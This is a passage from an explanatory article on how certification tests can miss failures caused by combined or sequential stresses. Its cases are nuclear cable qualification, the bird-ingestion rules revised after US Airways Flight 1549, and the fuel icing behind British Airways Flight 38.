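Applying stresses in sequence can reveal interactions in which one stress weakens a part and a later one breaks it, but it can miss interactions that need both stresses at once. In a real plant, heat and radiation act together for decades, and steam and radiation act together during an accident. To find out whether a sequence is a fair substitute for simultaneous exposure, a laboratory has to compare the damage from three tests: stress A followed by stress B, B followed by A, and both at once. If all three do the same damage, the sequence is adequate. Otherwise, the laboratory needs a sequence that does at least as much damage as simultaneous exposure.

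The order of radiation and heat can affect how much some plastics degrade. Radiation can leave unstable compounds called peroxides in polyethylene. Later heat breaks them down, which starts further oxidation. If the heat comes first, the peroxides have not yet formed, so the total damage can be smaller.

Speeding up the ageing creates further uncertainty. Laboratories usually estimate how much faster a material ages at a higher temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

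acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T1 − 1/T2)]

T1 is the service temperature and T2 the oven temperature, both in kelvins. E is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the ageing reaction is to temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a cable spends 40 years at 50 °C and has an activation energy of 1 electronvolt, an oven at 120 °C ages it about 600 times faster, so the laboratory can reproduce the 40 years of ageing in 24 days. If the true activation energy is 0.8 electronvolts, those 24 days represent only about 11 years of service.

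Radiation testing has a similar difficulty, which is why the rule mentions dose-rate effects. A cable that receives 1 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) an hour accumulates about 350,000 grays in 40 years. A laboratory source can deliver that dose in 35 hours at 10,000 grays an hour. But much of the damage to plastics comes from oxidation, which needs oxygen to seep in from the surface. Under intense radiation, the outer layer uses up the oxygen before it can get further. If oxygen use rises in proportion to the dose rate, the depth the oxygen reaches falls with the square root of the dose rate. Irradiating the cable 10,000 times faster would then make the oxidised layer about 100 times thinner, for example 0.02 millimetres instead of 2. The laboratory cable would have received the same total dose but could be in much better condition inside.

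*Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (1984), the NRC's guide to meeting the rule, lists oxygen diffusion, humidity and accumulated deposits as sources of uncertainty, and concludes that artificial ageing cannot simulate every significant type of degradation. The rule still requires owners to consider all significant types. If ageing a specimen to its full life is impracticable, they may age it to a shorter one. They must then replace or refurbish the equipment at the end of that shorter life, unless continuing checks show that it can last longer.

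Plants have practical reasons to keep testing in sequence. Ovens, radiation sources, shaking tables and steam chambers are usually separate facilities, and a test that applied heat and radiation together at realistic rates would take decades. The order also roughly follows the equipment's expected history, since ageing comes before an accident. Some products can be exposed to combined stresses at faster rates, as in some newer tests of solar panels, but this would not remove the dose-rate problem.

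### What the margin covers

Under the rule, margins account for "unquantified uncertainty", such as variations in production and inaccurate test instruments. That purpose is narrower than making up for whatever the test sequence misses. Owners must add margins on top of any caution already built into their estimates of the accident conditions, unless they can quantify that caution and show that it contains enough margin.

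A small margin may fall far short of covering an interaction between stresses. Suppose insulation fails when its damage reaches 100 units. Heat alone does 40 units, radiation alone does 35, and the two applied in sequence do 75. Raising the radiation dose by 10% in the sequential test brings the total to 78.5, and the insulation passes. But if heat and radiation do another 30 units when they act together, the damage in service reaches 105 even at the normal dose, and the insulation fails. An engineer who uses a margin to protect against interactions needs some measurement of how large they can be.

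### Older plants and recent changes

The NRC published the rule in January 1983, when many reactors were already running. Owners of plants licensed before late February 1983 had until May of that year to list the equipment that was already qualified and submit a schedule for testing or replacing the rest. The NRC could extend the final deadline to November 1985, and beyond that in exceptional cases. Owners did not have to requalify equipment that the NRC had already required them to qualify under earlier guidelines. Replacement parts must meet the new rule unless there are "sound reasons to the contrary", so some older plants have come under the stricter requirements part by part.

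As of July 2026, section 50.49 had not changed since August 2015. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, which contains the section, carried a notice that pending documents would modify that part of the regulations, but the notice did not specify section 50.49. Federal regulations now also include Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for reactors. According to CustomsMobile's copy from May 2026, Part 53 requires designers to evaluate possible degradation from ageing, fatigue, chemical interactions, temperature and irradiation that may affect how safety equipment performs.

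### Electromagnetic disturbances

Electronics must also withstand radio signals, lightning surges and static discharges. Standard tests apply these disturbances one at a time, usually to a new unit. Safety engineers object that disturbances coincide in service, and that the equipment's protection against them deteriorates with age. For example, corrosion can weaken the electrical contact between a metal case and its lid, and vibration can loosen the connection that earths a filter. A new unit's pass is therefore weak evidence that a unit would pass after ten years in damp air. Ageing the unit before testing would account for the deterioration, but not for disturbances that coincide.

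Two radio signals can also have an effect that neither has alone. Many electronic components respond non-linearly to strong signals, so signals at 900 and 901 megahertz can combine inside a circuit to produce a third at 1 megahertz, the difference between them. If the circuit is sensitive at 1 megahertz, it may malfunction even though it passed tests at 900 and 901 megahertz separately. A test that steps through 1,000 frequencies at three seconds each takes 50 minutes. Testing every pair would take about 17 days, and every group of three nearly 16 years, all at a single signal strength and from a single direction.

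IEEE 1848, a standard on managing the safety risks of electromagnetic disturbances, addresses this problem by adding design techniques to the ordinary tests. These techniques limit the harm when a disturbance gets through. The system can compare results from two channels built on different principles, use error-detecting codes to flag corrupted data, and move to a safe state when a check fails. Engineers do not have to predict which combination will cause an error, but the system has to detect the error in time and have a safe state to move to, which is easier to provide for a factory machine that can stop than for an aircraft in flight.

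## Jet engines: the bird test and US Airways Flight 1549

A bird test on a jet engine has to combine the engine's power with the bird's weight, speed and point of impact, all at the same instant. The maker cannot apply these conditions one after another, as nuclear laboratories do with radiation and steam, and a single test can ruin an engine, so the US rule specifies only a few combinations. The main one used full take-off power. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese with its engines at a lower power and lost thrust in both.

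### The test at take-off power

Most airliners have turbofan engines. A large fan at the front pushes most of the air around the engine's core, and this air produces most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it before fuel burns in it. The core turns the fan, so an engine with a wrecked core produces almost no thrust even if its fan is intact.

Paragraph (c) of the federal regulation *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion* (Title 14, eCFR) sets out a test that simulates a flock of small or medium birds. For an engine the size of those on an Airbus A320, the maker fires one bird of 1.15 kilograms (2.5 pounds) at the core and three to five birds of 0.7 kilograms at the rest of the engine's face, all within about a second. The engine must then run for about 20 minutes at varying power without shutting down or permanently losing more than 25% of its thrust.

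The maker has to find out, by analysis or component tests, which bird speed, fan speed and point of impact do the most harm. But the rule limits the search to engines running at 100% of take-off thrust or more, and to bird speeds that aircraft normally reach below 1,500 feet.

Full power is severe for the fan blades, because a faster blade hits the bird harder, but it is much milder for the core. A bird that strikes the fan breaks up, and its remains slide back across the blades while the rotation throws them outward, away from the core intake at the centre. They end up further out if the fan turns faster, or if they spend longer on the blades because the aircraft is flying more slowly or the blades are wider from front to back.

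A simple calculation shows how much the two speeds matter. Suppose the remains slide freely along a blade of width c while the aircraft flies at speed v. They stay on the blade for a time of about c/v. If the bird hits at a distance r from the shaft and the fan rotates at a rate ω, the remains move outward by roughly

½ × r × (ω × c / v)²

The formula ignores blade twist and how the bird breaks up, so it is useful only for rough comparisons. It implies that a 10% slower fan reduces the outward movement by about 19%, and a 10% faster aircraft reduces it by about 17%.

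Changes in fan design also made the test easier on the core. According to the FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), modern engines have wider fan blades than engines in service when the agency adopted the test in 2000. At take-off power, wider blades throw more of the bird clear of the core, so the required test became weaker evidence of the core's ability to withstand a bird strike.

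### The 2007 rule and the argument over worst cases

In October 2007 the FAA added a test for larger flocking birds, whose numbers were growing. The engine maker fires one bird of 1.85 to 2.5 kilograms at 200 knots into the outer half of the fan blades while the fan turns at least as fast as it would at 90% of take-off thrust. The engine must then keep at least half of its take-off thrust and run long enough to simulate a return to the airport. The test applies only to engines with an inlet of at least 2.5 square metres, so engines the size of the A320's are exempt.

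The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations to the FAA, wanted a harder test that represented a worst-case scenario. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007) sets out the NTSB's objections and the FAA's replies. The NTSB noted that some flocking birds weigh more than 8 pounds, the largest size on which the FAA had based the rule. It wanted the test run at full take-off thrust, because pilots can select it and the impact might then be more severe. It also suggested testing blades that already had the kind of damage they pick up in service, and using data from after 1999, when the FAA's study ended.

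The FAA rejected these suggestions and adopted the rule as proposed. It aimed to limit how often large birds cause a catastrophe, across the world's fleet, by disabling more than one engine. The FAA argued that to do this, the tests had to cover "a sufficient percentage of possible parameter combinations". It could estimate the threat from 30 years of records covering over 325 million flights, and it had also allowed for more bird strikes in future. The worst possible combination was hard to predict, and designing for it was beyond the engine technology of the time.

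The FAA replied to the point about worn blades that certification applies to undamaged products and that the test left a substantial margin for ordinary bird strikes. Engine makers also had to check the damage they allowed in service against the certification requirements. The FAA saw no sign in the data since 1999 that the threat had changed.

Suppose one bird strike in ten involves a very heavy bird, one in ten happens at full thrust, and one in ten hits a damaged blade. If these are independent, all three coincide in one strike in 1,000. An engine built for that strike would probably be heavier and burn more fuel on every flight. For similar reasons, building codes don't require structures to withstand the worst snow and the worst wind at once.

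However, a test covers a combination of conditions only if it stresses the part that might fail at least as much as the combination would. Firing a bird into the outer half of the fan can cover a large share of the combinations that would break a blade, but it provides very little evidence about the core.

### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 left LaGuardia Airport for Charlotte, North Carolina. About two minutes later, at about 2,800 feet and 230 knots, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese. Its engine fans were turning at about 82% of full speed. Each engine took in at least two birds, which caused major damage to both cores, and the pilots landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010), all 155 people on board evacuated, and five had serious injuries.

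NTSB investigators found no evidence of problems with the engines before the flight. The engine type had met the bird rules in force when it was certified, as well as an expected rule that did not yet apply to it. According to NTSB slides on the accident, the engine type was certified in 1993, and the bird in the core test weighed 2.5 pounds. The geese weighed about 8 pounds each.

The fan speed and airspeed also made it easier for the birds' remains to reach the core. By the formula above, the remains would move outward only (0.82 × 150/230)², or about 0.29, times as far in the accident as in a test at 100% fan speed and 150 knots, which is near the slow end of normal flight at low altitude. The 2000 rule required the maker to look for the worst bird speed only up to 1,500 feet, and the accident happened above that altitude.

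The NTSB made two recommendations on engine testing. In A-10-64, it asked the FAA to run the small and medium bird test at the lowest fan speed expected in a minimum-rate climb, instead of at 100% fan speed. In A-10-65, it asked the FAA to consider extending the large-bird test to engines with inlets smaller than 2.5 square metres and requiring a test of the core.

In its comments on the proposed large-bird rule, the NTSB had asked for more thrust in that test, and it now asked for a slower fan in the medium-bird test. Both requests make sense, because a fast fan is harder on the blades and a slow one lets more of the bird into the core. No single fan speed is the worst case for the whole engine, so engineers must decide which failure they are looking for before they choose the worst-case conditions to test. If the FAA had agreed to full thrust in 2007, the large-bird test would have been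 harder on the fan but would still not have tested the core in a climb.

### What the accident data showed

In March 2013 the FAA asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee to consider both recommendations and to check whether the existing tests met their safety objective (Federal Register, 2013). The objective was that birds should cause more than one engine to lose power on no more than one flight in 100 million. The committee's working group assumed that flights last two hours on average and that 18% of these multi-engine power losses end in catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the objective corresponds to about 0.9 catastrophes per billion flight hours.

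The working group used a database that industry, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had updated after the accident. It held about 11,300 records covering over 250 million flights from 2000 to January 2009, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2012). In its own report of February 2015, the working group found that the fleet was on course to meet the objective and that the statistics alone would not justify changing the core test. This supports part of the FAA's 2007 argument. At the target rate, 250 million flights would include two or three losses of power in more than one engine, so one such accident does not show that the rate was too high.

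The working group recommended a change anyway, because it concluded that the take-off test did not challenge the core as the FAA had intended. It had counted how often engines were left with less than half of their take-off thrust after bird remains entered the core:

| Phase of flight | Cases with bird remains in the core | Cases with less than half of take-off thrust left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
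| Take-off | 320 | 3 | 0.9% |
| Climb | 219 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Approach | 290 | 12 | 4.1% |
| Landing | 143 | 3 | 2.1% |

The working group put the risk in a climb at 5.7 times the risk at take-off, which is the ratio of 17 cases to 3. This does not account for there being fewer core ingestions in the climb. Comparing the shares in the table gives a ratio of about eight.

These numbers are rough. The phase of flight is unknown for 40% of the core ingestions, and many harmless ones go unreported. The database also counts any trace of a bird in the core, even if the bird mainly struck another part of the aircraft. Differences in bird weight could explain some of the gap between phases. Of eight cases in which a bird of more than 8 pounds left remains in the core, four led to a major loss of power, compared with about 5% for identified birds of up to 2.5 pounds. However, in simulations by engine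 makers, more of the bird reached the core as the fan slowed or the bird's speed increased, which supports the working group's explanation.

The highest share of power losses occurs in climb, when the fan turns more slowly than at take-off but faster than on approach. At take-off, the fan throws most of the bird's remains outward, away from the core. On approach, more of the bird can reach the core, but the parts it hits are turning more slowly. In climb, a substantial part of the bird can enter the core while it is still running fast. Tests only at the highest and lowest power could therefore miss the most dangerous setting.

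### Bird weight and the choice of test

The working group advised against extending the large-bird test to engines of the A320's size. The fan blades on Flight 1549 had not suffered severe damage and could probably still have produced substantial thrust, so the accident did not reveal a weakness in the fan requirements, and the large-bird test would not have changed the outcome.

The working group also compared a large bird fired at the core under the 2007 conditions with a medium bird fired at it in a climb. In simulations, 39% of the 1.85-kilogram large bird (about 0.72 kilograms) and 52% of the 1.15-kilogram medium bird (about 0.60 kilograms) entered the core. Despite the difference in mass, the impact energy there differed by no more than 2%, because the aircraft and fan speeds were lower in the large-bird test. The group concluded that a medium bird in a climb was a sufficient test of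 the core.

The comparison does not cover the birds that Flight 1549 hit. If 52% of an 8-pound (3.6-kilogram) goose entered the core during a climb, the core would take in about 1.9 kilograms, three times as much as in the simulated medium-bird test. An engine could pass the new test and still fail after ingesting a goose that size.

The FAA accepted the working group's report in 2015 and published its proposal, *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition*, in the Federal Register in July 2018. The proposal lists six options. Some would have dropped the existing core shot or moved it to climb conditions, another would have added a core shot to the large-bird test, and the last would have left the rule unchanged. The FAA decided to keep the take-off test and add a separate climb test. The existing core shot also strikes the fan blades at full power, so replacing it would have removed useful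 evidence about them.

The FAA also considered firing two medium birds into the core, because each engine on Flight 1549 had taken in at least two birds. It rejected this as "needlessly burdensome", since two such birds very rarely enter the cores of several engines at once.

### The new climb and approach tests

The FAA published the final rule in April 2023, and it took effect on 5 June, more than 14 years after the accident. The flocking-bird tests now compare as follows:

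| Test | Fan setting | Bird speed | Heaviest bird | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium birds | At least 100% take-off thrust | Most harmful normal speed below 1,500 feet | 1.15 kg | Core and fan |
| Large bird (2007) | At least the fan speed for 90% take-off thrust | 200 knots | 2.5 kg | Outer half of fan blades |
| Climb (2023) | Lowest expected climb thrust at 3,000 feet | 261 knots | 1.15 kg | Point that sends most material into the core |
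| Approach (2023) | Approach idle at 3,000 feet | 209 knots | 1.15 kg | Point that sends most material into the core |

The FAA chose 3,000 feet because 91% of bird strikes happen at or below that height. The bird speed is based on the general speed limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet. That limit is for indicated airspeed, which a cockpit instrument derives from air pressure. At 3,000 feet, an indicated 250 knots is a true speed of 261 knots.

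After the bird enters, nobody may touch the throttle for a minute, because pilots need time to understand what has happened. The engine may produce less than half of its take-off thrust during that minute, as long as moving the throttle can bring it back to that level. It must then run for 13 minutes at half of take-off thrust or more, followed by about six minutes at lower power to simulate a landing.

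Some engines throw all traces of a bird clear of the core during a climb. This is a good feature, but it means the climb test would not measure the core's strength. Makers of these engines must instead run the approach test, with the fan at its slower approach setting. The engine needs to run for only about seven minutes afterward, because an aircraft on approach is already lined up with the runway.

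The working group tried to set a minimum amount of bird material that must enter the core in the climb test, but found this too difficult to measure. The rule therefore requires the approach test only if no material enters the core. An engine that takes in even a trace is exempt, although its core has barely been tested. The requirement to aim the bird at the point that sends the most material into the core reduces this problem but does not remove it.

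The FAA allows a maker to combine the climb test with the take-off test if the fan speeds are within 3% of each other. It raised the limit from a proposed 1% after engine makers, Boeing and the Aerospace Industries Association said that fan speed typically changes by 3 to 5% between take-off and climb even if the pilot leaves the throttle alone. The maker still has to fire the core bird at 261 knots in a combined test. By the rough formula, a fan that turns 3% faster throws the remains only about 6% further outward, so the combined test should be nearly as hard on the core as a separate one. The change mainly helps makers of engines for smaller business jets, which often climb at close to full thrust.

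### Costs and benefits

The FAA also had to show that the benefits of the test justified its costs. It assumed that manufacturers would certify three new engine types each year, plus two more every third year, for ten years. They would build an average of 220 engines of each type per year. Stronger parts would make the engines heavier, and the FAA estimated that the extra fuel would cost $821 per aircraft per year. The benefits would come from avoiding accidents and diversions.

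| Total over 27 years, in 2020 dollars | 7% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $73.7 million | $121.6 million |
| Costs | $64.0 million | $85.4 million |
| Net benefit | $9.7 million | $36.2 million |

A discount rate gives less weight to money that people gain or spend later. At 7%, a dollar in ten years counts for about half a dollar today. The higher rate reduces the benefits by 39% but the costs by only 25%, because more of the benefits come late in an engine's life.

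The 2018 proposal estimated costs of $52 million and benefits of $61 million, in 2016 dollars. The FAA revised its analysis after the engine maker GE objected that it left out the cost of developing engines that could pass the new test. In the final analysis, at the 7% rate, costs would exceed benefits if the benefits were only 14% lower. The benefits depend on how many rare accidents the test prevents, so the estimate is not precise enough to settle whether the test is worth its cost.

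### Which engines the rule covers

The climb or approach test applies to turbofans of every size whose makers applied for certification after the rule took effect. GE wanted an exemption for its largest engines, with inlets of 3.9 square metres or more, because the database contained no case of one losing power because of core ingestion. The FAA replied that these engines had made too few flights to prove the point. The working group's data support the FAA. Engines of the A320's size made 41% of the flights and had 20 such losses, while the largest engines made 2% of the flights. If both sizes were equally likely to lose power this way on any given flight, we would expect about one loss among the largest engines, and the chance of seeing none would be more than one in three.

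The rule does not apply to engines already in service, which the FAA could change only through a measure such as an airworthiness directive. It also does not apply to new engines built to designs covered by earlier applications, such as the CFM International LEAP, which GE said was in production at nearly 3,000 engines a year. The working group warned that many engines with good safety records might fail the climb test. It recommended exempting modified versions of existing engines from the test unless the change lets more of a bird into the core or makes the core easier to damage.

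As of June 2026, the large-bird test still applies only to engines with inlets of at least 2.5 square metres. A new engine the size of the A320's must therefore keep running after a 1.15-kilogram bird enters its core. It is also tested with a single 2.75-kilogram bird aimed at the fan, but after that it only has to avoid hazards such as an uncontrolled fire or high-energy debris.

The corresponding European requirement is EASA's CS-E 800. EASA told the FAA before the 2018 proposal that it intended to add similar tests, and in its 2023 rule the FAA describes the two sets of requirements as harmonised. Harmonisation is meant to let a manufacturer certify an engine in both markets with one set of bird tests.

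## Aircraft fuel systems: ice and British Airways Flight 38

The bird tests specify an engine power, and the FAA had to amend them after testing at that power missed a failure. The US rule on ice in aircraft fuel instead specifies an amount of water and leaves the manufacturer to find the worst temperature. In January 2008 a Boeing 777 landed short of the runway at London Heathrow because ice had restricted the fuel flow to both engines. The aircraft had flown through very cold air, but the ice had formed in parts of the fuel system that were warmer than the worst case engineers had in mind.

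### A rule that names no temperature

Jet fuel normally contains a little water, some of it dissolved and some suspended as droplets. As the fuel cools, dissolved water forms more droplets, which freeze into small crystals between −1 and −3 °C. These crystals can block narrow passages and filters.

Section 25.951(c) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires that a fuel system be able to keep working throughout its range of flow and pressure with cold fuel that contains water. The manufacturer must start with fuel saturated with water at 80 °F (27 °C), add 0.75 cubic centimetres of free water per gallon (about 200 parts per million), and cool the mixture to "the most critical condition for icing likely to be encountered in operation".

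This wording can apply to any design, but a manufacturer can test only the condition it believes is most critical. According to the FAA's *British Airways Flight 38, G-YMMM*, a review of the accident's lessons, engineers widely believed that icing would be worst near the fuel's freezing point, which is −47 °C or lower for the type of fuel on Flight 38. If icing got steadily worse as fuel cooled, they would be right to test only the coldest conditions in the envelope.

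Boeing showed that much of the 777's fuel system complied by similarity, meaning the parts had already met the standard and worked well on earlier aircraft. The screens over the fuel pump inlets, for example, dated back to the Boeing 707. Sleight and Carter (2010), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport*, the final report of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explain that full-scale icing tests are very difficult on large aircraft, so manufacturers rely instead on industry knowledge, component tests and service experience. Boeing tested the whole fuel system on the ground and in flight, but not with ice.

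Rolls-Royce made the engines and tested their fuel components under a similar European requirement, including the fuel-oil heat exchanger, in which hot engine oil flows around more than 1,000 thin tubes carrying fuel. This cools the oil and warms the fuel, which protects the parts downstream from ice. Rolls-Royce ran wet, cold fuel through the heat exchanger at the flow rates for taxiing, take-off, climb, cruise and descent, then at take-off rates again to simulate an abandoned landing. The heat exchanger passed with fuel containing about 600 parts per million of water, more than twice the required amount and roughly 15 times as much as investigators later found in samples from Flight 38.

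Two certification tests gave odd results. In a test of a 777 fuel pump, the flow became restricted at temperatures below −12.2 °C, and the engineers attributed this to ice on an inlet screen in the test rig. At the start of one heat exchanger test, the pressure drop across the part rose slightly. The engineers thought ice had probably built up in the rig and come loose, and a repeat test was satisfactory. They treated the ice as a flaw in the test, but ice can also build up in an aircraft's pipes upstream of its heat exchangers.

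### The flight from Beijing

Flight 38 left Beijing for London on 17 January 2008 with 152 people and 79 tonnes of fuel. The crew expected unusually cold air and watched the fuel temperature in case the fuel turned to wax. The temperature fell to −34 °C, well above the −57 °C at which that fuel would have frozen. The aircraft was lightly loaded, and the pilots climbed gently for the passengers' comfort, so the engines burned fuel slowly for most of the flight.

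The investigators' most likely account of the ice is as follows:

| Stage | Fuel temperature | Fuel flow | Ice in the pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines fed from the centre tank | Warm fuel in pipes that cross the cold main tanks | Low | Starts to form on the pipe walls |
| Engines fed from the main tanks | Falls from −21 to −34 °C over about five hours | Low | Builds up more slowly in the tanks, perhaps faster in the warmer engine pylons |
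| Approach | Rises to −22 °C | Rises and falls, then rises sharply | Comes loose and collects on the heat exchangers |

During the final approach, the autothrottle commanded more thrust. Both engines began to respond, but the right engine lost power at a height of 720 feet, and the left did the same seven seconds later. The valves that control the fuel supply opened fully, with no effect. Both engines kept running above idle but could not produce enough thrust for the aircraft to reach the runway. It hit the ground 330 metres short of it, 57 seconds after the right engine lost power. One passenger was seriously injured.

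The ice left no trace, so the evidence for it is indirect. Fresh damage inside the engines' high-pressure pumps showed that something upstream had starved them of fuel. The right engine's oil pressure also fell during acceleration. Hot oil is thinner, so the drop suggests that ice had blocked some of the heat exchanger's tubes and kept it from cooling the oil properly. The data for the left engine ended too early for the same check, and the AAIB concluded only that a blockage at that engine's heat exchanger was the most likely explanation.

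The investigators also compared Flight 38 with records of other flights. The AAIB (2010) found that only Flight 38, out of 175,000 flights, combined low fuel flow in the cruise, high flow on approach and low fuel temperature. Its temperatures alone were unusual but not unique. The search covered about 350 recorded quantities, which weakens this evidence, because almost any flight would be unique in some combination of that many. The investigators also used laboratory results to guide the search, so it was not an independent check on those results.

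### The sticky range

Ice crystals in fuel stick readily to surfaces and to each other between about −5 and −20 °C, which engineers call the sticky range. They stick most at about −12 °C. In colder fuel the crystals are harder and tend not to stick.

For the investigation, Boeing used a test rig to measure the effect. After three hours at a flow of 6,000 pounds (2,700 kilograms) an hour, fuel at −12 °C had left 1 to 2 millimetres of ice on the pipe walls. Fuel at −20 °C left a similar thickness, but spread less evenly. At −34 °C there was very little ice, so a manufacturer that tested only the coldest fuel would have seen almost none of this build-up.

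For much of the cruise, the fuel in Flight 38's main tanks was too cold for ice to stick easily. But the pipes in the engine pylons had warmer surroundings, so the fuel there may have been warm enough for ice to stick. Ice that has already stuck to the pipe walls also stays there when the fuel gets colder. In one test, Boeing cooled the fuel from −12 to −33 °C over seven hours, at about the same rate as on the accident flight. The pipes ended up with about as much ice as after three hours at −12 °C.

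Flow rate matters in a similar way. At low flow, ice can build up on the pipe walls, and a sudden increase in flow can strip it off. A test at constant low flow might never release the ice, and a test at constant high flow would give it less chance to build up. Many hours of low flow followed by high flow is much more dangerous than high flow followed by low flow.

Suppose an engineer tests all six combinations of three temperatures and two flow rates, starting each test with clean pipes. The system could pass every test and still fail in service if the failure depended on earlier conditions. Covering every sequence of two stages would take 36 tests, and every sequence of three would take 216, even before the engineer varied how long each stage lasted. The after-effects of earlier conditions, which made the results of the Navy's amplifier experiment harder to interpret, caused the failure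 on Flight 38.

A test can miss a hazard even when it runs the conditions in a realistic order. Rolls-Royce's certification test followed the order of a flight and ended with a return to high flow. However, the requirement specified water "evenly dispersed" through the fuel, so the test did not show what would happen if ice from the aircraft's pipes arrived all at once.

### What the laboratory tests showed

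To find out how much ice it takes to block a heat exchanger, Boeing injected water into cold fuel, where it froze and travelled along the pipe as a "snowball". According to the AAIB, as little as 25 millilitres of water, less than two tablespoons, could restrict the flow, though the FAA's review gives 50 millilitres. Investigators estimated that Flight 38's fuel could have contained about five litres of water, of which 25 millilitres is about 0.5%.

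The fuel in these tests had about 100 times the concentration of water that the certification rules require. At the concentration in the European rule, about 260 parts per million, and a flow of 6,000 pounds an hour, 25 millilitres of water would take about 100 seconds to reach the heat exchanger. At 100 times that concentration, it would take about one second. The hot oil can melt a steady flow of small crystals almost instantly, but larger pieces of ice take several seconds to melt, and more ice can build up behind them.

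The snowballs restricted the flow only when the fuel was cold. At a flow of 6,000 pounds an hour, Boeing could not produce a restriction when the fuel in the tank was warmer than −15 °C. At 12,000 pounds an hour the limit was −10 °C, probably because the oil had more cold fuel to warm. Ice sticks best at about −12 °C, but at the lower flow it blocks the heat exchanger only at −15 °C or below. A test at a single temperature and flow rate may miss either the build-up or the blockage.

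Boeing then tested whether normal amounts of water could leave enough ice in the pipes. It fitted the rig with most of the fuel pipes from the right side of the accident aircraft, set them at the angles they have in cruise, and aimed for 90 parts per million of water, an industry standard for such tests. Twice, ice from the pipes in the pylon area melted to about 90 millilitres of water. A third sample measured 170 millilitres, but it may have been contaminated.

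The last step was to release the ice. After three hours of build-up at −20 °C, raising the flow to 10,000 pounds an hour had no effect. In later tests, Boeing opened the control valve fully, which would normally allow about 30,000 pounds an hour. AAIB's *Interim Report 2* (2009) gives the results:

| Heat exchanger | How the ice came loose | Highest flow (pounds an hour) | Flow afterwards (pounds an hour) |
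|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Increased flow | 14,500 | 11,000 |
| Cold | Increased flow | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Hot | Increased flow | 14,900 | 11,000 |
| Hot | Increased flow | 19,000 | 17,000 |
| Cold | Warmer pylon, then increased flow | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The cold heat exchanger had no hot oil in it and acted as a strainer for the ice, so those tests were harsher than a real flight. In the first three tests, ice on the pump's inlet screen probably caused some of the restriction. The fourth test is the clearest evidence that ice from the pipes can block a working heat exchanger, but the remaining flow was about three times what reached either engine on Flight 38. According to the FAA's review, laboratory testing duplicated the accident. The AAIB more cautiously concluded that the tests proved the principle but could not fully reproduce the conditions.

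The build-up of ice also seemed random. Boeing ran several six-hour tests at −20 °C with the same batch of fuel. Some left hardly any ice, and others left about 6 millimetres along the bottom of the pipe. Part of the difference may have come from the water content, which varied between 45 and 150 parts per million despite careful metering. Some ice may also have come loose before the end of a test. If each run had a one-in-three chance of building up a dangerous amount of ice, a manufacturer that ran the test three times would still see no problem about 30% of the time.

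The cause of the blockage at the heat exchanger was easier to fix. The exchanger's tubes stuck out about 4 millimetres from the plate where the fuel entered. This part transferred heat poorly, so ice could collect there. Rolls-Royce made the tubes flush with the plate and removed the narrow crimps at their inlets. In tests, the new design coped with soft ice released in fuel as cold as −44 °C.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

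The original heat exchanger met its certification requirements. The AAIB concluded that those requirements did not account for ice building up and then coming loose, because the risk was "unrecognised at that time". The FAA's review goes further and calls the sticky range "previously unknown", but it also attributes the definition of that range to guidance from SAE, an engineering standards body. According to the AAIB, that guidance recommended icing tests in the sticky range and at various flow rates, but did not cover ice building up and coming loose throughout a fuel system.

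Researchers in the 1950s had already shown that water dissolved in fuel can, by itself, produce enough ice to block filters and small openings. In February 1958 an American B-52 bomber lost power in three engines as its crew abandoned a landing, and then in all of its engines on the next approach. It crashed short of the runway, killing three of the crew. Investigators found ice in the fuel system despite a fire.

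The B-52 crash clearly resembled Flight 38, but the inquiry into it blamed excess water and fuel pump screens that had no bypass. The industry responded with remedies for specific problems, such as fuel heaters, filter bypasses and better screens, and air forces began using an anti-icing additive. Flight 38's fuel contained a normal amount of water, and the aircraft had a heat exchanger that was supposed to deal with ice.

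By the time Boeing designed the 777, engineers knew that ice in fuel could stop engines, but not that normal amounts of water could leave enough ice on pipe walls to cause a blockage, or that so much of it could come off at once. Finding this out would have required long tests with realistic pipes and a sudden increase in flow, repeated several times. The AAIB found no published guidance on how much of a fuel system to include in such a test.

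The odd certification results gave engineers a chance to investigate further. The test rig may have caused the pump result, because ice also blocked the inlet screen on the investigators' rig six times, and they too attributed this to how the rig introduced water. The heat exchanger result is harder to dismiss, since its suspected cause was the same build-up and release of ice that investigators later identified on Flight 38. The accident was foreseeable in principle, but a manufacturer following the guidance of the time could easily have missed the risk.

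### Airworthiness directives as a fast remedy

In September 2008 the AAIB recommended interim measures, although it did not yet know exactly how the ice had restricted the flow. Boeing wrote new procedures for 777s with these engines, and the FAA made them mandatory that year through an airworthiness directive. If the fuel was colder than −10 °C, pilots had to apply maximum climb thrust for at least 10 seconds within the three hours before starting their descent. This was meant to flush out ice while the aircraft was still high and before too much had built up.

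If an engine still failed to respond, the pilots had to reduce thrust to idle for 30 seconds and then increase it to maximum. In every test, reducing fuel flow to idle let the hot oil melt the ice. The procedure would have been little use to the crew of Flight 38, who became aware of a possible thrust problem only 48 seconds before touchdown.

On 26 November 2008, a Delta Air Lines 777 with the same type of engine was flying from Shanghai to Atlanta. About nine and a half hours into the flight, it climbed, and the fuel flow to its right engine rose from 6,900 to 10,900 pounds an hour. The engine lost power 55 minutes later and recovered 23 minutes after that, when the crew reduced it to idle during a descent. The flight then continued safely to Atlanta.

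In the Delta event, the engine failed in the cruise, whereas Flight 38's engines lost power on approach. The Delta fuel never got colder than −22 °C, which was also the fuel temperature when Flight 38's engines lost power. This supports the AAIB's finding that Flight 38's minimum fuel temperature of −34 °C was not critical.

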